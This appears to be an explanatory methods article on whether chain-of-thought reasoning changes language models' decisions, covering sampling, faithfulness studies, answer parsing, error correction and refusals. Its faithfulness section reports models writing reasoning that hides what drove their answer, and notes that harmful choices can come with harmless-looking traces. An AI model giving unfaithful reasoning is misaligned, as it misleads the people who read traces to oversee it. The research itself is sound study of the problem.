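# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning changes the final decisions of language models

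## What it means for reasoning to change a decision

Many large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. People use these models to make decisions as well as to do math, such as whether to approve a loan or interview a candidate. The decision may not depend on the written reasoning, even though it appears to. A model might settle on "deny" as soon as it has processed a loan application and then write three paragraphs that lead to that answer. Or it might reach "deny" only because of something in the second paragraph. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), calls the science far from settled, even though reasoning models already solve open problems in mathematics.

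People disagree about whether reasoning changes a model's decisions partly because they use the same words to ask different questions. Knowing how a model produces an answer helps to distinguish those questions.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

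Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, report a case where the leading candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75%, "have" at 43.91% and "need" at 3.18%. Greedy decoding picks "know". Sampling from those probabilities picks "have" in about 44 runs out of 100, and the model then continues from a different text.

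Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of the terms, and that order changes with the hardware and the workload. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can yield different tokens at temperature zero depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a second run gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, which flipped the greedy choice.

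Such flips can spread further when the reasoning is long. Yuan and colleagues ran several models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. At a common 16-bit precision, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long traces. Computing in 32-bit precision removed the variation on that test almost entirely. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot, but a single run is still only one sample of a model's behavior. Studies should therefore measure the decision distribution, which is the shares of "approve" and "deny" when the same prompt runs many times.

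### Prompted reasoning and reasoning mode

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that adding a few worked examples to a prompt, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", made models write intermediate steps and do better on hard problems. Since late 2024 developers have trained models to write these steps without such prompts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out one such training method in detail. For a first version, R1-Zero, the company used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, with the reasoning and the answer in separately tagged blocks. Its score had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format. Nothing in the score depended on what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on the same mathematics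 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the traces grew longer without any reward for length. (The finished R1 went through further stages, including a reward for keeping the trace in one language.)

This kind of training favours reasoning that tends to be followed by the right answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. That gives some reason to expect the reasoning to affect the answer, at least on problems with a checkable solution, but much less reason to expect it to be an accurate account of the process. Only experiments can settle whether the reasoning also affects decisions without a checkable solution, such as whether to approve a loan.

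In current products, reasoning is a setting that makes the model write a trace before answering, and the way it works limits what outsiders can test. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, users can turn the setting off for some Claude models, but not for Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Even with the setting on, a model may skip reasoning when the request is simple. Users never see the raw trace, only a summary by a different model, or nothing. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning, and its GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept a reasoning effort of "none". People outside the companies therefore cannot simply turn reasoning off in these four models and compare the results.

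### Three questions

Let $x$ be the prompt and $d$ a decision category, meaning one of the fixed labels an answer can receive, such as approve or deny. Let $r$ be a reasoning trace, meaning the chain of thought from one run.

*Does reasoning shift the decision distribution?* This asks for a comparison of

$$p(d \mid x, \text{direct}) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(d \mid x, r).$$

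The left side is the probability that the model gives decision $d$ with no visible reasoning before it. On the right, $p(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes trace $r$ when it reasons, and $p(d \mid x, r)$ is the probability that it then gives decision $d$. The sum runs over every trace the model could write, so it gives the overall probability of $d$ with reasoning on. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses the same sum and states that it differs from the model's non-thinking probability. If the two sides are equal for every $d$, reasoning has not changed the distribution of decisions on that prompt.

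Suppose 60% of the traces for one application focus on the applicant's steady income and lead to approval 90% of the time, while the other 40% focus on debts and lead to approval 20% of the time. With reasoning, the model approves with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it approves 50% of the time when answering directly, reasoning has raised the approval rate by 12 percentage points. Researchers can't list every possible trace, so they run the prompt many times with and without reasoning and measure how much the frequency of each decision differs. Some researchers use a coarser comparison. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) checks whether turning thinking on changes the majority verdict on a prompt, refuse or comply, so a move from 60% refusals to 95% counts as no change.

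A particular trace determines the decision if $p(d \mid x, r)$, the probability of decision $d$ given input $x$ and trace $r$, is close to 0 or 1, and if another trace that the model could equally have written would have led to a different decision.

A trace can pass the first half of that test just by stating the answer in its last line. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that the trace determines a model's top choice but not how the remaining probability is spread over the other options, and attributes this to closing statements such as "therefore, the answer is". Measuring how early the outcome became fixed is more informative. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stop a trace at successive points and sample many continuations from each to show how the probabilities of the possible answers change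 as the text grows. In one of their examples, the answer 12 leads at first and then loses to 18. Their starting distribution, before any reasoning text, is the sum over traces in the formula above, not the direct-answer distribution, so movement along a trace is a different quantity from the shift between direct answering and reasoning.

*Could someone have predicted the decision before the model wrote the trace?* *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model decides before or after it reasons. The usual tool for testing this is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the decision from the model's internal activations.

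Three invented loan models show how the answers come apart.

| Invented model | Approvals, direct | Approvals, with reasoning | Approvals after a given trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive traces | 50% | 50% | 100% after half of the traces, 0% after the rest |
| Idle traces | 50% | 50% | 50% after every trace |
| Reversal | 0% | 100% | 100% after every trace |

Counting approvals does not distinguish the model whose trace determines its decision from the model whose trace has no effect, because neither shows a shift in approvals. Telling them apart requires holding a trace fixed and sampling the answer again.

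No one can usefully predict either model's decision in a single run before the first token of the trace. At that point, the model's internal state depends only on the prompt (rounding aside), so it is the same in every run of that prompt. The random draws come later, so the best possible forecast is a 50% chance of approval. A probe that does well across many prompts is therefore mostly separating prompts that nearly always end in approval from prompts that nearly always end in denial.

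The reversal model always denies when it doesn't reason and always approves when it does, whatever trace it writes. Its decision after reasoning is perfectly predictable, but reasoning still changes it, so predictability alone doesn't show that a trace has no effect.

Near-even cases occur in practice. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen3-8B to decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, running each prompt 100 times. They kept eight prompts with variable answers, on which the model answered yes 46.3% of the time on average. When they resampled from different points in the reasoning traces, some kinds of sentence reliably shifted the outcome. For example, remarks that a candidate was overqualified made "no" much more likely. This suggests that the reasoning affected the decisions, but because the study selected prompts with variable answers,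 it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Influence and faithfulness

All three questions are about whether the reasoning affects the choice or when the choice becomes fixed, whereas faithfulness is about whether the trace accurately reports what affected the choice. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require of a faithful trace that the stated steps be sound, that the conclusion depend on them, and that they leave out no relevant cause.

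Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, detected unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompt. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. Asked the reverse, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace the paper prints for the reversed question, the model drops the hemisphere comparison and argues that "south of" means little for places on different continents, without mentioning a leaning towards No.

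The full test covered 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten answers to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if three things held:

- accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards Yes or towards No across similar questions;
- the less accurate version was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had a rate of 0.04%, or two pairs. The lowest rates shouldn't be treated as exact, because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions were still ambiguous after filtering. All these models are well behind current ones, although *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many more unfaithful traces found without planted hints.

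Arcuschin and colleagues raise a competing explanation, that the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then actually determine the answer. As evidence against this, the model cited consistent facts and changed only the argument in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, and probes detected part of the bias before the reasoning began. The researchers acknowledge that neither observation establishes the direction of cause. They claim only that the model's behaviour across the pair doesn't fit a single stable rule.

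An unfaithful trace can still influence the decision. If the model had kept to the hemisphere argument, it would have answered Yes to the reversed question, so the argument about continents may well have led to the No. The trace omits whatever led the model to that argument. A faithful trace can also leave the decision unchanged, as when a model would deny a loan for low income with or without reasoning and writes that the income is too low.

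### Who depends on the answer

People who read traces to oversee models need both properties. If the decision doesn't depend on the text, a harmful choice can come with harmless-looking reasoning. If it does depend on the text but the text omits a cause, such as the candidate's ethnicity, a reader will approve an argument without knowing what led the model to it. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend a narrower use, in which a visibly bad trace is a good reason to distrust an answer but a good trace doesn't guarantee that the answer is sound.

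People who pay for reasoning care mostly about whether it changes the decision. OpenAI says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens, which it bills as output. Anthropic charges for the full trace even when it returns none of it. When the answer is one word, nearly the whole output bill is for reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) identifies the tokens written after the answer has settled as ones that stopping early could save. To find out whether reasoning changes decisions, a buyer has to compare answers with and without it prompt by prompt, because a lender could approve half of its applicants in both modes but approve different people.

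## Turning free-text answers into decision categories

A model asked about a loan usually writes a paragraph, which someone has to classify as "approve" or "deny" before counting approvals. If these classifications are wrong more often with reasoning on than off, the counts will differ even when the model's decisions are the same.

### Defining the categories first

Researchers should fix the categories before they read any answers. Every answer must fit exactly one category. Answers with conditions attached are the hardest to classify.

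Suppose a model that answers directly approves 50 of 100 applications and denies the rest. With reasoning, it approves 40, denies 40 and writes "approve if the applicant finds a co-signer" for the remaining 20. Counting the conditional answers as approvals gives an approval rate of 60%, a rise of 10 points. Counting them as denials gives 40%, a fall of 10 points, and dropping them gives 50%, no change. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher who chooses one after seeing the counts can also choose the result. It is safer to give conditional answers their own category and to state in advance how the main analysis will treat them.

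A codebook for the loan case might contain these rules:

| Answer | Category | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve, provided income exceeds $40,000" (the file shows $52,000) | Approve | The application already meets the condition |
| "Approve if a co-signer joins" (the file shows none) | Conditional | The condition is still open |
| "There is a case for both, but I lean towards denial" | Deny | A stated leaning counts as a choice |
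| "There are good arguments on each side" | Non-decision | The answer contains no choice |
| "Deny. On reflection, approve" | Approve | The last stated choice counts |

Non-decisions also include refusals and cut-off answers, which need finer rules of their own.

The options in a fixed list can still overlap. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) built *MORABLES*, a test in which models pick the moral of a fable from five candidates. They let human annotators mark several morals if these seemed equally valid, and ended up replacing at least one option in 152 of the 709 fables. A small pilot in which coders may assign two categories to an answer would expose overlapping decision categories in the same way.

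### First-token probabilities

A researcher can read a decision from the model's next-token probabilities, without having the model write anything. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:" and takes whichever option letter, or "yes" or "no", has the highest probability. A single pass gives a probability for every option, so there is no need to sample the answer hundreds of times. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists many studies of model opinions that use this method.

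Reading a model's decision from its first-token probabilities works if its reply would begin with one of the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers once had good reason to rely on this method because some older models could output only the available options, and others followed instructions so badly that nobody could interpret their free text. Chat models often begin with "Based on" or "I" instead. In those cases, the first-token probabilities of "A" and "B" describe replies the model would hardly ever write.

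*My Answer is C* (2024) compared chat models' first-token choices with their written answers and found that the first token heavily misrepresented the text, particularly on sensitive questions where a refusal was likely. First-token choices also changed more with the prompt's format and were more biased towards particular options than the written answers were. Marcuzzo and colleagues found that first-token probabilities gave the same results as the first token the model actually wrote, but both methods use only the first token, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches a full answer.

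In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) classified the text of models' replies, partly because some providers don't return token probabilities. They asked three models whether each of 1,000 criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and used string matching to sort the replies into Yes, No and Refuse. They also started each reply for the model with a phrase leading up to a choice between "yes" and "no". This makes replies easier to classify, but it may also push a model that would have hedged into choosing, so a study that uses such an opening should use it both with and without chain-of-thought reasoning.

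With reasoning on, the first token is part of the reasoning trace and doesn't show the model's decision. The researcher has to let the model finish reasoning, add an answer prompt such as "Therefore, the answer is", and read the next token. (Adding the prompt before the model finishes reasoning is a different experiment, called forced answer completion.) The result reflects only one trace, so the researcher still has to average over many.

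### A required answer line or field

Most studies tell the model to end with its answer in a set format, such as a line beginning "Final answer:" or a field in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A short program then extracts the choice the model marked as final, even if its earlier reasoning favored a different one.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how often pattern-based grading fails. They asked 36 models to finish with a "Final answer:" line on 15 question-answering and mathematics tasks. They compared the grader's results with labels from a large language model that read the whole output. Eleven people checked a sample of those labels, making 3,212 annotations, and agreed with 97.5% of them.

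The program sometimes found no usable answer line. Llama-3 70B omitted or garbled the line on over 60% of open-form mathematics problems, and Qwen-3 32B did so on about 20%. Outputs had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so some of those models may have reached it before finishing their answers. On multiple-choice questions, mid-sized and large models often had almost no such failures.

A program can extract an answer and still misread it. Qwen-3 32B's measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 23.8 points too low, and 23.3 of those points came from answers that the program found but failed to match to the right option. As a result, the model fell about 18 places in the ranking. In a loan study, the same error would occur if a program found "Final answer: I would approve this application" but couldn't classify it because it expected only the word "approve". The number of extracted answers alone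 wouldn't reveal this error.

The format can also affect what the researcher is measuring. A field that accepts only "approve" or "deny" rules out conditional answers. The order of the fields matters too. If the decision field comes first, the model gives its decision before it writes any explanation, so the result is a direct answer with a justification attached.

Asking a model to answer in words is safer than asking for a letter. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, report a case in which Gemma-3-12B reasoned its way to the right option and then gave the wrong letter. When they replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the option, the model's choice agreed with its reasoning. They used a small sentence-similarity model to match that text to the closest option. This matching needs care for loan decisions, because "I would approve this" and "I would not approve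 this" share nearly all their words.

### An ordered list of text patterns

When models stray from the format, researchers usually try several regular expressions in turn, which are patterns that describe the text to search for. In *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) look first for an exact match with one of the options, then for an option's text anywhere in the answer, and finally for an option letter.

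Nowak and colleagues report how often they needed each pattern in such a list. They ran 13 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and asked the models to think step by step. Their main rule takes the text after the last "answer is" in the output. If that finds nothing, the program looks for "Answer:", then for the exact wording of any option, and finally takes the last sentence.

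| Model | Main rule | "Answer:" or option wording | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75% | 10.16% | 17.09% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75% | 6.47% | 9.78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82% | 4.54% | 3.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.81% | 0.88% | 3.30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.56% | 0.67% | 0.76% |

The other eight models were all above 95% on the main rule. Nowak and colleagues checked the DeepSeek failures by hand and attribute them mostly to formatting, such as missing spaces. Qwen3-8B can also write long traces but rarely failed, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. The failure rate for the whole list of rules is practically zero for every model, but only because the last rule accepts any sentence, so it doesn't show how many of the extracted answers are correct.

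MMLU-Pro's own scoring code has a looser fallback that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. This can match the pronoun "I", so an output ending "this is the best I can do" would be scored as option I. If every rule fails, scoring code usually picks an option at random.

Random filling does little harm when failures are rare, and Nowak and colleagues almost never needed it. If the main rule were the only one, however, random filling would badly distort a comparison of modes. Suppose a model approves 80% of applications in both modes, and the parser fails on 1% of direct answers and 27.25% of reasoned ones, regardless of the decision. If a coin flip fills the gaps, the measured approval rate is 79.7% for direct answers and 0.7275 × 80% + 0.2725 × 50% = 71.8% for reasoned ones. Reasoning then seems to make the model about 8 percentage points stricter. The coin flip is also wrong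 half the time, so about 14% of the reasoned answers would get the wrong label. Leaving failures as a separate category avoids both problems.

Patterns can be very accurate on narrow tasks if they are tested. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) used them to extract times and dates from model answers. Two annotators labelled 3,600 responses, and on the held-out test set the patterns agreed with the human labels at least 98% of the time for every model. Patterns tend to do worse when the wording is open. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), they produced few false alarms on hospital discharge summaries but had limited coverage. They flagged acute kidney injury in 3.5% of notes, well below the rates from language models and diagnosis codes.

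### A second model as extractor

A researcher can also give the answer and the list of categories to a second language model and ask which category fits. This handles paraphrases such as "I'd pass on this one", which a list of patterns would probably miss.

In the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the pattern-based grader agreed with the reference labels on 88.7% of MMLU-Pro answers, and Qwen-3 14B agreed on 97.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rates were 68.0% and 95.3%. Model size mattered a lot, since the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 agreed on only 56.9% of MMLU-Pro answers, far fewer than the pattern-based grader. These models were grading answers against a known solution, which is easier than deciding whether a hedged paragraph about a loan amounts to a denial.

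*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) is closer to that job, because the models had to read a grade of blood-vessel narrowing out of a written report. It measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each label 90% of answers "deny" at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. On a version of kappa that penalises large errors more, a Llama model scored 0.974 against radiologists' annotations and patterns scored 0.946. Against a separate reference examination, the models scored between 0.411 and 0.453 and the patterns scored 0.335. These lower scores reflect both extraction errors and real disagreement between the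 two medical examinations. For the same reason, a check on a decision parser should compare its output with a person's reading of the same answer, without judging whether the decision was good.

Language models don't always extract answers more accurately than text patterns. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) tested both on extracting lists of names and numbers from model responses. Patterns alone scored 0.283 on F1, which combines precision (how many extracted items are right) and recall (how many right items the method finds). A language model alone scored 0.133, and patterns with a model as backup scored 0.152. Recall was similar for all three, but the model's precision was 0.088, compared with 0.268 for the patterns, so the model was mostly adding wrong items.

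Combining the two methods worked far better in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which compared the same models through an API and a chat website. The researchers removed the website's formatting and ran the same extraction procedure on both sets of answers, using pattern matching first and GPT-4o-mini for whatever the patterns missed. The procedure extracted an answer 99.9% of the time, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 98.7% of 1,280 items. For most of the tests, however, the reviewer checked only answers that the procedure had marked as wrong or unreadable, so the audit provides little evidence about answers wrongly marked as correct. Similarly, a loan study that checked only the answers classified as denials would miss denials misclassified as approvals.

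An extractor that reads the trace may also infer a decision that the answer doesn't state. If the trace supports denial and the answer is vague, the extractor may return "deny". Showing the extractor only the text after the reasoning reduces this risk.

### Human coding

Human annotation is the standard for judging every other method, but it is slow, and annotators also disagree. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, two annotators judged only whether a stated time was correct, and they agreed on between 90.8% and 99.2% of responses, depending on the model. In a trial round for *MORABLES*, which included some deliberately ambiguous fables, annotators choosing the best moral reached kappas of 0.6 to 0.75. Agreement on loan answers labelled with a fixed codebook is probably closer to that in the first study, except when the answers are conditional or two-sided.

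Coders can also favour a hypothesis without meaning to. Someone who expects reasoning to make a model more cautious may code "approve with some reservations" as a conditional approval when it follows a long reasoning trace, but as a full approval when it appears in a short answer.

### Why direct and reasoned answers fail differently

A direct answer usually names one option, so almost any rule reads it correctly. When a rule does fail, it is often because the answer is short and contains no keyword. A trace tends to name several options before the model settles on one, for example:

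> The income is steady, so at first glance I would approve. But the repayments would take up 60% of it. Deny.

A rule that takes the first match returns "approve", the option the model later rejected. Some methods that work well on short answers have the same problem. Ma and colleagues mention a study that kept only the first line of each response, which in a reasoned answer would often be the start of the trace. Searching for an option's text anywhere in the output is just as risky unless the program first removes the trace.

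Taking the last match is better, and Nowak and colleagues do this for each of their patterns. It still fails if the model adds a remark after its decision, as in "Deny. If the applicant clears the card debt, you could approve." The problem is easier with reasoning modes that put the trace in a separate block, because the program can discard that block and search only the answer. Prompted reasoning has no such boundary, so the best protection is to require a final line that states the decision.

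### Correcting the shares

In a hypothetical test, a model approves 50 of 100 applications both with and without reasoning. The parser reads every direct answer correctly. Among the reasoned answers, it recognises all 50 approvals but misreads 10 of the 50 denials as approvals, because the model mentions approval before rejecting it. The measured approval rate with reasoning is therefore 60%, a false increase of 10 percentage points.

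Two error rates are enough to undo this. Sensitivity is the share of true approvals that the parser labels "approve", here 50 out of 50, or 1. Specificity is the share of true denials that it labels "deny", here 40 out of 50, or 0.8. If $\theta$ is the true share of approvals, the observed share $p$ is

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta).$$

The first term counts the approvals that the parser recognises, and the second counts the denials that it misreads. Solving for $\theta$ gives

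$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.6 + 0.8 - 1}{1 + 0.8 - 1} = \frac{0.4}{0.8} = 0.5.$$

The numerator subtracts the false approvals that the parser would report even if the model denied everyone, which is 20% here. The denominator adjusts the scale, because the parser's figure rises only from 20% to 100% as the true share rises from 0 to 100%. Dividing the observed excess of 0.4 by this range of 0.8 shows that the model approved half of the applicants. The formula dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology, where it corrects disease rates measured with an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to grading by language models and estimates both rates from hand-labelled examples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

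The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. If the researcher had hand-labelled 50 reasoned denials and found 10 misread, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 67% to 89% for specificity and from about 40% to 55% for the corrected approval share. With 500 labelled denials and the same proportion misread, the interval for the corrected share would narrow to roughly 48% to 52%.

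Each mode also needs its own sensitivity and specificity. If a researcher applies the same rates to both, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by the denominator, which makes a false shift larger. In the example, applying the rates for reasoned answers to the direct answers changes their correct 50% to 37.5% and increases the false shift from 10 points to 12.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real data. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge model's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers; the denominator was only 0.094 for Gemma, against 0.382 for Qwen. Using separate error rates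 for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. A parser that poor needs replacing, because correction can't make its results reliable.

Researchers sometimes apply error rates measured on one group to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. It resampled both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times for its confidence intervals, which is good practice. But the hand-labelled examples contained no pairs of human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that applying the rates to such pairs is an untested assumption. Applying a parser's error rates on direct answers to reasoned ones would rely on the same assumption, with more reason to doubt it.

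The formula corrects the share of answers in each category. It can show that 10 of the 60 reported approvals are false, but not which ones. A flip rate depends on the label of each item, so the formula alone can't correct it. The researcher has to improve the parser or code the answers by hand.

### Validating the parser

A study that compares direct and reasoned answers can check its parser as follows.

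1. Write the codebook and the parser using a separate set of answers, then freeze both.
2. Draw a random sample from each condition, including answers that the parser handled without trouble. A few hundred per condition is a reasonable start, and more if one decision is rare.
3. Remove the traces and anything else that reveals the condition, and shuffle the answers together. If the decision appears only inside the reasoning, coders will have to see it, and the study should report that they were not fully blind.
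4. Have two people label every answer independently, without seeing the parser's label. Report their kappa, and let a third person settle disagreements.
5. For each condition, count how often the parser assigned each label to each true category. With two categories, this gives sensitivity and specificity. Fiedler recommends reporting both with confidence intervals, along with the difference between conditions in the denominator of the formula.
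6. If the error rates differ, fix the parser and test it on a fresh sample. If they still differ, correct each condition with its own rates and publish the raw shares next to the corrected ones.

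## Refusals, evasive answers and answers cut off before the end

Some runs end without a usable choice. A model may decline to judge a loan application, discuss it without reaching a verdict, or use up its tokens while still reasoning. Dropping these runs and computing percentages from the rest works only if the missing runs would have split the same way as the others. That assumption is doubtful when comparing direct and reasoned answers, because reasoning can change how willing a model is to answer, and long traces hit token limits that direct answers never reach.

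### Five kinds of non-decision

| Kind | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model or the provider's safety filter declines the request | A refusal code, or text such as "I can't advise on this" |
| Evasive answer | The model discusses the question but doesn't choose | A normal ending with no choice in the text |
| Malformed answer | The model finishes, but its answer fits no category | A normal ending with an answer that a person can't classify either |
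| Truncated answer | The output reaches a limit before the model states its choice | A code for reaching a length limit |
| Provider error | The service fails and returns no answer | An error message in place of a response |

If a person can classify an answer and the program can't, the parser is at fault and needs fixing.

Providers attach a code to each response to show why the output ended. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, every successful response from Claude includes this code, whereas an error means that the request itself failed. The code `refusal` means that Claude declined, and `model_context_window_exceeded` means that the response filled all the space the model has for text, so users should treat it as truncated. The code `max_tokens` means that the response reached the user's own token limit, according to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*. Some refusals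 come from the service's safety filters, which Anthropic says differ between models.

Other companies use different codes. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) lists `content_filter` for services that follow OpenAI's format and `SAFETY` or `RECITATION` for Google. A program that recognised only one company's code would report a refusal rate of zero for all the others.

Researchers should check the stop code before they parse the text. A truncated trace may break off just after "at first glance I would approve", and a parser would record that as an approval. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a tight token limit can turn such fragments into recorded answers.

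The codes don't catch every refusal, because a model can also decline in ordinary text. In one example from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), GLM-4.7 had to recommend whether Russia should join a ban on nuclear tests, and it filled the answer field with "I cannot provide this recommendation". The researchers coded this as a refusal because the model explicitly declined on safety or ethical grounds. *JudgeSense* counts only refusals that the provider flags, so it would count the same answer as malformed. Refusal rates from the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

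Jensen and colleagues put every other response without a valid answer into a single "failure" category, including those that hit the token limit. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 was given options A to C and answered "D", stating a preference for diplomatic and economic measures, which weren't on the list. A trace that ran out of tokens may not have reached a preference, so it is better to count the two kinds of response separately.

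### Two ways to handle refusals

*JudgeSense* tests whether models that grade text return the same verdict when the instruction is worded differently. It covers 25 models and 880 items, each with two wordings, and its main score is the share of cases in which the two verdicts match. The researchers turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. Their results therefore concern wording, but missing verdicts cause the same problem in a comparison of direct and reasoned answers.

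Every call has one of three outcomes: a verdict, a refusal or a malformed answer. Separating refusals from malformed answers mattered most for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a task about COVID-19 research, where the model had to pick the more relevant of two passages. Its 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers. If refusals were counted as malformed answers, the malformed rate would be 41.7%. Among the 751 calls that the model didn't refuse, the rate was 22.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

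Bellibatlu and colleagues count a malformed answer as a disagreement, because the model did complete a response. They leave refusals out of the main score and then check the effect in two ways:

- They compare models only on the items that every one of them answered under both wordings. For the three Claude models this left 187 of 250 items, and each model's result moved by less than 0.01.
- They keep all the items and count every refused call as a disagreement, which is the harshest reading.

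The first check makes the comparison fair, but only for items that no model refused. It doesn't measure how a model would have judged the items it refused as too sensitive. The second check keeps those items but counts a refusal as if it were a conflicting verdict.

They reject treating refusal as another verdict, because a model that refused everything would then get a perfect score for consistency. That is a good objection when the score is meant for choosing reliable graders. It is weaker when the question is whether reasoning changes the outcome, since an applicant who gets a refusal in both modes has received the same response twice. A study of that question can treat refusal as its own category, provided it reports how often refusals occur.

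Dropping refusals is also a problem because the wording of the prompt and the use of reasoning can each affect whether the model answers. If a model refuses the most contentious loan applications when reasoning is on, the applications it answers in that condition will be easier ones, and the approval rate could rise without any change in how the model judges a given applicant.

### Worst-case bounds

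A researcher who doesn't know how the missing runs would have turned out can still work out the limits. Let $a$ be the share of all runs that approve and $m$ the share that are non-decisions. If every missing run would have denied, the approval share is $a$. If every one would have approved, it is $a + m$. The true share $\theta$ must lie between them:

$$a \le \theta \le a + m.$$

For a difference between reasoned answers (R) and direct answers (D), the lowest value assumes that all missing reasoned runs would have denied and all missing direct runs would have approved. The highest value assumes the opposite:

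$$a_R - (a_D + m_D) \;\le\; \theta_R - \theta_D \;\le\; (a_R + m_R) - a_D.$$

This range is $m_R + m_D$ wide, so it spans 20 percentage points when 10% of answers are missing in each condition. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. For Sonnet on the COVID-19 task, Bellibatlu and colleagues could only narrow the agreement between wordings to between 0.486 and 0.746, because 130 of the 500 pairs had no known result.

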